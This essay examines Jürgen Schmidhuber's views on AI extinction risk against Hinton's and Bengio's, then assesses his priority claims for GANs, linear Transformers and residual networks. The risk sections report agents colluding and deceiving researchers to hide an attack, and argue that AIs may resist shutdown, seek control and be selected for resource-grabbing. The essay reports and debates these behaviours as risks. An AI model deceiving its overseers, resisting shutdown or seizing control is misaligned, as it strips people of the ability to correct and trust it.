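A slowdown seems more plausible now than it did then. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports that OpenAI and SpaceX have backed calls by their rival Anthropic to slow the development of the most advanced models. Hinton thought this was better than nothing but wanted the government to have independent evaluators test the models. He compared good regulation to a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes, which is close to Schmidhuber's idea of channelling AI, although Schmidhuber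 expects much of the steering to come from commercial incentives.

Readers of the 2011 interview noticed a different problem. One agreed that self-improving AI would get out of hand once somebody posted the recipe, and was shocked that Schmidhuber hadn't drawn the obvious conclusion that whoever finds the recipe shouldn't publish it. This objection is strong because, on Schmidhuber's own account, the trouble starts with publication. The best reply is probably that secrecy doesn't last. He said in July 2026 that whenever a company releases a record-breaking language model, an open-source equivalent follows within a few months. But a few months could still help people trying to build defences.

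It may also be possible to build AI that makes predictions but can't act on its own. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, founded a non-profit called LawZero to develop such systems. According to The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct*, LawZero's $30 million would pay for about 18 months of basic research, while most commercial labs are moving towards systems that act. This supports Schmidhuber's view of where money is pushing AI, but it doesn't show that this direction is safe.

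### Good uses and worse weapons

Schmidhuber often points out that AI already helps people, for example in medicine. In 2023 he spoke of a "tremendous bias towards good AI", because companies make money from products that customers like. He is right about this, and Hinton also expects immense benefits, including new medical treatments. But the question is whether a small chance of disaster outweighs the benefits, and the fact that most AI projects are harmless is little evidence about that. Bengio says that even a 1% chance of a catastrophe such as extinction is unacceptable (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*).

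Commercial pressure also doesn't always favour products that are safe for everyone. Schmidhuber told Jazzyear that there will be "enormous commercial pressure" to build self-replicating machines, because their owners will become very rich. He expects these machines to spread through space in a way that humans can't follow. Customers can punish a company whose chatbot insults them, but it's hard to see how they could influence a machine society that no longer needs them.

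On deliberate misuse, Schmidhuber told Hessie Jones in Forbes that people who use a new weapon, from sticks and rocks to rockets and drones, soon face the same weapon in their opponents' hands. This is a reasonable argument about rival armies, but it assumes that the defenders have time to catch up and that their AI does what they want. Hinton questions the second assumption. He told the *Atlantic* in September 2026, as Ma reports, that even without a bad actor an AI may derive subgoals "that cause it to want to get rid of people".

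Schmidhuber's comparison with nuclear weapons was fair in 2024, when hydrogen bombs on rockets could destroy a city within seconds and no AI could do anything similar by itself. But we can worry about both, and the word "currently" limited his answer to the present. In 2011 he had guessed that the risks from AI were less predictable than other existential risks, which is a reason not to judge them by what AI can do now. By September 2026, Hinton was citing an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which OpenAI's agents worked together and deceived the researchers to hide what they had done. The attack was nowhere near an extinction event, but it shows agents doing harmful things that nobody had asked for, a risk that the comparison with bombs leaves out.

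### Frogs and ants

His favourite argument is that Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's energy, so ambitious AIs should want to be elsewhere. He also argued to The Hindu that being smarter than something doesn't create a wish to exterminate it, since humans are much smarter than frogs and yet there are lots of frogs.

The energy figure is right, and over millions of years the argument might be too. But the AIs would have to start on Earth, where we live, because the mines, power stations and factories they need to build the first spacecraft are here. Even with more sunlight available near Mercury, they would still have uses for Earth's resources while they were building, and that period matters most for our survival.

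It's also possible to kill without wanting to, as a construction crew does when it pours concrete over an ants' nest. Schmidhuber admitted this in the same answer about frogs, when he said that humans have accidentally exterminated many species, including some we never knew existed. He seems to have meant this as an aside, but it's the main point of the people who worry about indifferent AI. He replied that at least we would avoid the "silly conflict" of the Schwarzenegger films. That is a good answer to the fear of a war like the one in the films, but a poor answer to the fear that AI would kill us by accident.

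He also argued that people have most to fear from other people, because they share the same goals and have to fight each other for them. But two agents with different final goals can still need the same land or electricity. This is roughly what Hinton means by subgoals. An AI can't finish its task if someone switches it off, so almost any task gives it a reason to protect itself, and taking control is often "the way to get stuff done". Bengio describes machines that are much smarter than us and have their own preservation goals as a "competitor to humanity".

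Hinton said that a moderately intelligent AI asked to reduce carbon dioxide might decide to get rid of people, whereas a really smart one would realise that we wanted less carbon dioxide so that people could live better. This partly supports the optimists, because more intelligence would help an AI avoid such misunderstandings. It wouldn't help if the AI understood what we meant but cared only about the goal as stated.

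### Would curious AIs protect us?

Schmidhuber expects AIs to be interested in humans, at least at first. Since 1990 he has worked on *artificial curiosity*, in which a program gets rewards for finding things it can't yet predict. He told The Hindu that a curious AI will be "super interested" in us and in its own origins. He also argued that this fascination will motivate AI scientists to protect life, according to Metacast's *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs* (2025), the notes to an interview that Machine Learning Street Talk released in January 2025 but filmed earlier.

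Interest in humans is a weak reason to expect AIs to protect them. Biologists are interested in frogs, for example, and still dissect them. Curiosity might give an AI a reason to keep some humans alive, perhaps in conditions we wouldn't choose, but not to care how we feel about it. Curiosity also runs out, because a program rewarded for surprises gets no more reward from what it has learned to predict. Schmidhuber said that AIs would be interested in us "as long as they don't understand life and civilisation". After that, he expects them to be much more interested in each other.

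He has also compared AIs to children. He told Jazzyear that we can't prove in advance that a baby won't grow up to be a serial killer, but a good education improves the odds. This is a better argument, since training clearly does affect how AI systems behave. But in 2011 Schmidhuber thought an AI would probably become vastly more capable than all of humanity within days, which no child does. He told The Hindu that parents can't be sure their children will do the right thing, especially if the children are smarter. He found it reassuring that engineers can examine a network after a car crash and work out what went wrong, but this helps only if people survive the accident.

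### The survivors

The 2011 argument about selection is the most serious difficulty for all these reassurances. If AIs with many different goals compete, and the ones that gather resources and multiply best come to dominate, then our safety depends on the goals of those dominant AIs. Some early AIs may well be curious about or fond of us. But if protecting humans takes any resources, the AIs that do it are at a disadvantage against those that don't.

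In a July 2026 interview, Schmidhuber argued that selfish robots will learn to help and even care for each other when they face tasks that none of them can do alone. Humans could benefit from the same process as long as they have something to contribute. However, he also said that minds that stay at the human scale will become irrelevant.

Competition among AIs might also never begin. One of the 2011 commenters thought it contradictory to expect an AI to become vastly superhuman within days and also expect many AIs to compete afterwards, since the first one could take over. Another replied that the world is big and that an AI without physical means could run into many practical problems. If the first commenter is right, selection matters less, nearly everything depends on the goals of one machine, and we would have to make sure that machine was friendly before anyone switched it on. A formal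 proof of its friendliness may well be out of reach, as Schmidhuber thought in 2011, but none of his later arguments makes this precaution unnecessary.

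## Do Schmidhuber's claims to credit for deep learning hold up?

Schmidhuber's claims partly hold up. His group published versions of several important ideas years before the people who usually get the credit. His case is strongest for residual networks, the design that made it practical to train networks with more than a hundred layers. He is right about linear Transformers, but he overstates how much his 1991 system has in common with ordinary ones. His claim to GANs, a way of training networks to generate images, depends on how broadly we define an invention. There is little evidence that the people who designed Transformers and GANs took the ideas from his early papers.

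### The course of the quarrel

In *My First Deep Learning System of 1991*, Schmidhuber (2013) called himself "obsessed with proper credit assignment". He meant credit for people, although in machine learning the term means working out which weights in a network contributed to a result.

In 2015, Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun, who then ran AI research at Facebook, reviewed deep learning in *Nature*. Schmidhuber responded that the three "heavily cite each other" but "fail to credit the pioneers of the field". LeCun told the New York Times in 2016 that Schmidhuber was "manically obsessed with recognition" and kept claiming credit he didn't deserve. LeCun said Schmidhuber would "systematically stand up at the end of every talk" to claim credit for what the speaker had just presented, generally without good reason. Schmidhuber answered that LeCun had said this "without any justification, without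 providing a single example".

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun then shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and Schmidhuber objected to that too. In 2020 he criticised Japan's Honda Prize for honouring Hinton, and this time Hinton replied on Reddit, though he thought a public debate would only encourage Schmidhuber. Hinton said he had never claimed to have invented backpropagation, and that people in other fields had found it long before his co-author David Rumelhart did so independently. He and his co-authors hadn't cited those people in their first paper, he said, because they didn't know the history. He did claim to have made backpropagation popular by showing clearly that it could learn interesting internal representations.

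The 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, awarded to Hinton and John Hopfield, renewed the dispute over credit. Schmidhuber published two more notes in 2026. In one, from March, he argues that JEPA, a design LeCun proposed in 2022, is essentially identical to a 1992 system called predictability maximisation. Both train networks to produce matching representations of related inputs while keeping those representations informative. Lifeboat Foundation's *The 2022 JEPA is essentially the 1992 PMAX* reproduces LeCun's reply, in which he joked that he "invented everything" because he had written $f(x)=0$ in high school and every theory is a special case of it.

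The other note, *Munich 1991* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2026), came out in June. In its preface, David Ha of Sakana AI writes that "virtually every core building block" of today's large language models dates from a few months of 1991. Ha is a serious researcher but not a neutral judge, since his company made Schmidhuber its chief scientific adviser three months later.

These arguments mix up who published first, whether the old and new methods are mathematically the same, and whether the old work influenced the new. Dates usually settle who was first. Comparing the methods takes some algebra, and the answer can depend on how much of the old method we're willing to change. Showing influence requires citations, drafts or the recollections of the people involved, because researchers often reinvent things.

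### GANs and the curiosity networks

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set two networks against each other. A generator $G$ turns random numbers $z$ into, say, a picture of a face. A discriminator $D$ looks at a picture $x$ and outputs the probability that it came from the training data. They compete over a single quantity:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

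If the discriminator gives a generated picture a 10% chance of being real, the second term is about −0.1. If it gives the picture a 90% chance, the term falls to −2.3. The generator is trained to lower this term. In the ideal case, the generated pictures end up distributed exactly like the training data, and the discriminator gives every picture a 50% chance of being real.

Schmidhuber has proposed two ancestors of generative adversarial networks. In the curiosity networks of 1990, a controller chooses actions and a world model predicts what the agent will observe as a result. The world model is trained to reduce its prediction error and the controller is trained to increase it, so the controller chooses actions whose results the model can't yet predict. In *predictability minimisation*, from 1991, an encoder represents data as several numbers. A predictor is trained to predict each number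 from the others, and the encoder is trained to make those predictions fail, so that no number repeats information from the rest.

| Method | One network outputs | Its opponent outputs | What they compete over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity networks (1990) | An action | A prediction of what the agent will observe | Error in the prediction |
| Predictability minimisation (1991) | A code for a given input | A prediction of each part of the code | Error in the predictions |
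| GAN (2014) | A new example, such as a picture | The probability that an example is real | Error in telling real from generated |

*Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)* (Schmidhuber, 2019), which acknowledges the AlgoRNN grant, turns the curiosity system into a GAN. Schmidhuber limits each episode to one action, which is a picture, and gives the controller only noise as input. The environment contains a set of real pictures and returns 1 if the controller's picture is in the set and 0 otherwise. In a fixed share of episodes, a real picture replaces the controller's own. The world model then has to predict whether the environment will return 1 or 0, as a GAN's discriminator does.

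The algebra is correct. If half the pictures are real and we measure the world model's error in logarithms, its average error is exactly −½ times the quantity in the GAN formula, so a controller that maximises the error does what a GAN generator does.

But the real pictures are an addition to the old system. Schmidhuber compares inserting them to a standard trick in reinforcement learning, where an agent occasionally takes a random action. The comparison seems weak, because a random action carries no information about what the designer wants, while the discriminator can learn what real pictures look like only from the real pictures. Without them, the controller would almost never produce a picture in the set, the world model would learn to output 0 every time, and the controller would have nothing to learn from. So a good part of Goodfellow's invention is in the changes needed to turn the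 old system into the new one.

Schmidhuber also applies a stricter standard to his own predecessors. Programs that learned by playing against themselves date from 1959, but he distinguishes them from his 1990 networks because they didn't use unsupervised neural networks, model data or learn by gradient descent. The distinction is fair, but Goodfellow could use the same kind of argument against the 1990 networks, which didn't learn to imitate a set of examples. The serious point behind LeCun's joke about $f(x)=0$ is that showing that a method is a special case of an older one doesn't show that the special case was easy to find.

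### Goodfellow's answer

The GAN preprint of June 2014 doesn't discuss either ancestor in its section on related work. When Goodfellow submitted the paper to NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, an anonymous reviewer asked how it related to predictability minimisation and whether the method should "perhaps be called 'inverse PM'". The team replied that the competition in the older method was "more qualitative than formal", and that nearly all engineering involves competition between two forces. They also complained that it was hard to write a paper in this area without several people asking to be cited. The exchange is in NIPS's published reviews of *Generative Adversarial Nets*.

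In the final version, Goodfellow and colleagues call predictability minimisation the most relevant earlier work on competing networks and list three differences. First, they write that competition is the sole training criterion in a GAN, whereas the older method used it only to regularise a network that was learning something else. Second, a GAN is a true minimax game, in which one side maximises what the other minimises. Third, one GAN network produces a rich output that becomes the other's input, whereas predictability minimisation compares the two networks' outputs number by number.

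Schmidhuber has a good reply to the claims about the sole criterion and the minimax game. A 1996 paper on predictability minimisation says that the code units maximise "essentially the same objective function the predictors try to minimize", and some of his systems had no other task. However, predictability minimisation makes codes from data, while a GAN makes data from random codes. With an added decoder, the older method could have generated new examples, but Schmidhuber concedes that, to his knowledge, no paper on it mentioned this use.

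As for influence, Goodfellow recalls in Bauman (2025), *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs*, that he got the idea at a going-away party in Montreal in 2014. Fellow students wanted to check generated images by comparing statistics on every triplet of pixels. There were far too many triplets, so he suggested letting a second network learn which features to check. He went home, adapted code from an earlier paper and generated recognisable handwritten digits that night. This is the inventor's own account, given eleven years later, but it fits the documents, in which predictability minimisation first appears after a reviewer raised it.

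Other people had similar ideas. Schmidhuber credits Olli Niemitalo with describing a GAN-like design, without the source of random noise, in a 2010 blog post. Niemitalo later recognised his idea in a talk by Goodfellow and said that Goodfellow had done the hard work of getting good results from it. If several people can reach much the same design, similarity alone is poor evidence that one of them got it from another.

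Schmidhuber therefore has a good claim to credit for early work on unsupervised neural networks that compete through gradient descent, and later papers on GANs should cite it. His broader claim that he published the GAN principle in 1990 is defensible only if the principle doesn't include learning to imitate examples. According to Analytics India Magazine, he raised the similarity between his work and GANs at NIPS in 2016, when GANs were already popular.

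### Transformers and fast weights

Schmidhuber's claim about the linear Transformer is more exact. The AlgoRNN team showed in 2021 that attention without the softmax performs almost the same computation as the fast weight programmer, which he described in a March 1991 technical report. The similarity is in the formulas themselves, so it is hard to attribute to a generous reading of the report.

The Transformer that Google researchers introduced in 2017 does use softmax, though, and this makes a large difference. It weights each past token in proportion to $\exp(k^\top q)$, where $k$ is the token's key and $q$ is the current query. To store this in a fast-weight matrix, we would have to split the exponential into a part that depends only on $k$ and a part that depends only on $q$:

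$$\exp(k^\top q) = \phi(k)^\top \phi(q).$$

This is possible only if $\phi$ has infinitely many dimensions, which would make the matrix infinitely large. The ordinary Transformer avoids the problem by keeping every key and value.

The 2017 design also combined several parallel attention operations, information about each token's position, normalisation and a training recipe. Andreas Maier (akmaier) lists these in *Five Months in Munich*, a June 2026 newsletter written with some help from AI, and adds that the combination suited the hardware. It would be unfair to fault a 1991 report for its lack of scale, since computing was millions of times more expensive then, but the choice of operations was also part of the invention.

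Maier concludes that the mathematical ancestry of Transformers goes back further than the usual citations suggest, but that the 2017 paper did something different and important. That seems right. He also endorses Schmidhuber's rule that an inventor should get credit for inventing a method and a populariser only for popularising it. The rule is sensible, but "populariser" is the wrong word for the 2017 team, who invented a new combination that worked far better than what came before.

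There's little sign that the fast weight programmer influenced the transformer. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, cites the LSTM but not the fast weight programmer. The transformer's attention came from machine translation, where Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Bengio had added it to recurrent networks in 2014. The influence we can document came much later, on the DeltaNet family.

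Schmidhuber isn't always careful about the distinction. In an interview about his Munich years, he said that his 1991 network was "based on the same principles used today by the transformer networks" in systems like ChatGPT. A general reader would take this to mean much more than a match with the linear version. In the June 2026 note, which Maier quotes, he also writes that the two papers with the most citations within three years of publication are "directly based on the work of 1991". He presumably means the papers on Transformers and residual networks. For the Transformer, "directly based" is a claim about influence, which the mathematical match doesn't establish.

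### From LSTM to residual networks

Until 2015, researchers rarely trained networks with more than 20 to 30 layers, because adding more made the results worse. A *residual network*, or ResNet, gets round this by adding each layer's input $x$ back to its output:

$$y = F(x) + x.$$

The layer only has to learn the change $F(x)$, and it can leave $x$ unchanged if no change would help. Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft published the design in December 2015, after winning that year's ImageNet image-recognition contest with it.

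Seven months earlier, Schmidhuber and his students Rupesh Kumar Srivastava and Klaus Greff had published *Highway Networks* (2015). The formulas appear side by side in *Residual LSTM* (2017), a paper on speech recognition. A highway layer computes

$$y = T(x)\,H(x) + (1 - T(x))\,x,$$

where $H(x)$ is the new content and the gate $T(x)$ is a number between 0 and 1 for each unit. With $T$ at 0, the layer passes its input on unchanged. This closely resembles the LSTM's memory cell, except that the LSTM carries information across time steps and the highway network carries it through layers. Highway Networks cites both the original LSTM paper and the later one that added the forget gate, so here the influence is clear. The idea of a path with a fixed weight of 1 goes back further, to Hochreiter's 1991 thesis, and Schmidhuber credits him for it.

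In *Deep Learning* (2019), an essay on his group's work in 1990 and 1991, Schmidhuber calls ResNets highway networks "whose gates are always open". This isn't quite true of the formula above, because the gates $T$ and $1-T$ add up to 1 and so can't both be fully open. Setting $T$ to ½ gives half the output of a residual layer, and after 50 such layers the direct copy of the input would have shrunk by a factor of $2^{50}$. But the highway paper first gives a more general form with two separate gates, which is exactly a residual layer when both gates are 1.

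Kaiming He and his colleagues cited Highway Networks but described the work as concurrent with theirs, and pointed out that nobody had shown highway networks becoming more accurate beyond 100 layers. The citation shows that they knew of the design before they published, but not that they got the idea from it. Removing the gates improved the design by simplifying it, and made very deep networks standard in computer vision. Schmidhuber says that highway networks do roughly as well on ImageNet, citing *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (2016), which compares the two at 50 layers. His own group ran that comparison, so an independent one would be stronger evidence.

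Some outside researchers accept the lineage. *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025), a review of landmark designs, links the forget gate to highway networks and then to ResNet. But it also says that networks typically performed worse beyond 30 layers until the ResNet team's work, which overlooks the earlier results from highway networks. Schmidhuber's complaint about missing credit is fair in this case. Transformers also use residual connections, so his group's work on LSTM and highway networks may have influenced them through ResNet, even if the fast weight programmer didn't.

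### The Nobel Prize and the older pioneers

Schmidhuber acknowledges that some of deep learning began outside his lab. He wrote a long annotated history of AI to credit the field's founders, many of whom he thinks the usual accounts neglect (Schmidhuber, 2022). He credits Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa, working in Ukraine, with the first working learning method for deep networks in 1965, and Seppo Linnainmaa with publishing modern backpropagation in 1970. In 2011, his own team ran image-recognition networks on graphics processors, using a type of design that Kunihiko Fukushima had introduced in Japan decades earlier.

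Schmidhuber's attack on the Nobel Prize is mostly on behalf of these researchers. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Press release* (2024), Hopfield and Hinton won for "foundational discoveries and inventions" behind machine learning with neural networks, including Hopfield's associative memory, which can store and reconstruct patterns. Schmidhuber called the award "a Nobel Prize for plagiarism" in a March 2025 reply to *IAIFI Research Panel* (2025), a post on a machine learning mailing list. He wrote that the winners had republished methods by Ivakhnenko and the Japanese mathematician Shun-ichi Amari without citing them.

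Schmidhuber has a good case on priority, at least against Hopfield. In 1972, ten years before Hopfield's best-known paper, Amari described a network that learned to store patterns and recall them. Hopfield's analysis of such a network in terms of energy, a concept borrowed from physics, was influential in its own right. The case against Hinton is weaker. The Academy honoured Hinton for the Boltzmann machine, which finds patterns in unlabelled data. Ivakhnenko's method of training a network layer by layer is quite different.

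"Plagiarism" is a much stronger charge than failing to cite someone. Schmidhuber allows that it may have begun unintentionally, but argues that it became deliberate when later surveys still didn't credit the originals. Most people use the word for copying, and he offers no good evidence that Hopfield or Hinton copied anyone. Hinton also acknowledged the earlier work on backpropagation in his 2020 reply. Their real disagreement is over how much credit is due for showing that a known method is useful. LeCun took Hinton's side in the argument over JEPA, when he wrote that "Ideas are a dime a dozen" and that making them work is what matters. But if ideas are that common, there is little reason not to cite the people who had them first.

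Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of deep learning, has also criticised Hinton's Nobel Prize. He thinks Hinton has had a profound influence on the field but finds it unclear what exactly he won for. In *Two Nobel Prizes for AI, and Two Paths Forward*, Marcus reports that even Steve Hanson, a long-time defender of Hinton, agreed that the Nobel committee didn't know the history of neural networks very well.

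### Who is the "father of AI"?

In the headline of its 2016 profile, The New York Times suggested that AI may call Schmidhuber "Dad" once it matures, and others have called him the father of modern AI. Researchers joke about being "schmidhubered" when he publicly challenges the originality of their work, and some think he has received less recognition than he deserved because of his confrontations.

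The title "Father of AI" doesn't fit the history well, even as Schmidhuber tells it. The LSTM alone would make him one of the most important people in the field, but AI had existed as a discipline for several years before he was born. Stephen Grossberg, who has modelled the brain with neural networks since 1957, writes in *Some scientific history that I experienced relevant to the recent Nobel Prizes* that his colleagues call him the Father of AI. Schmidhuber himself has called Ivakhnenko the "father of deep learning".
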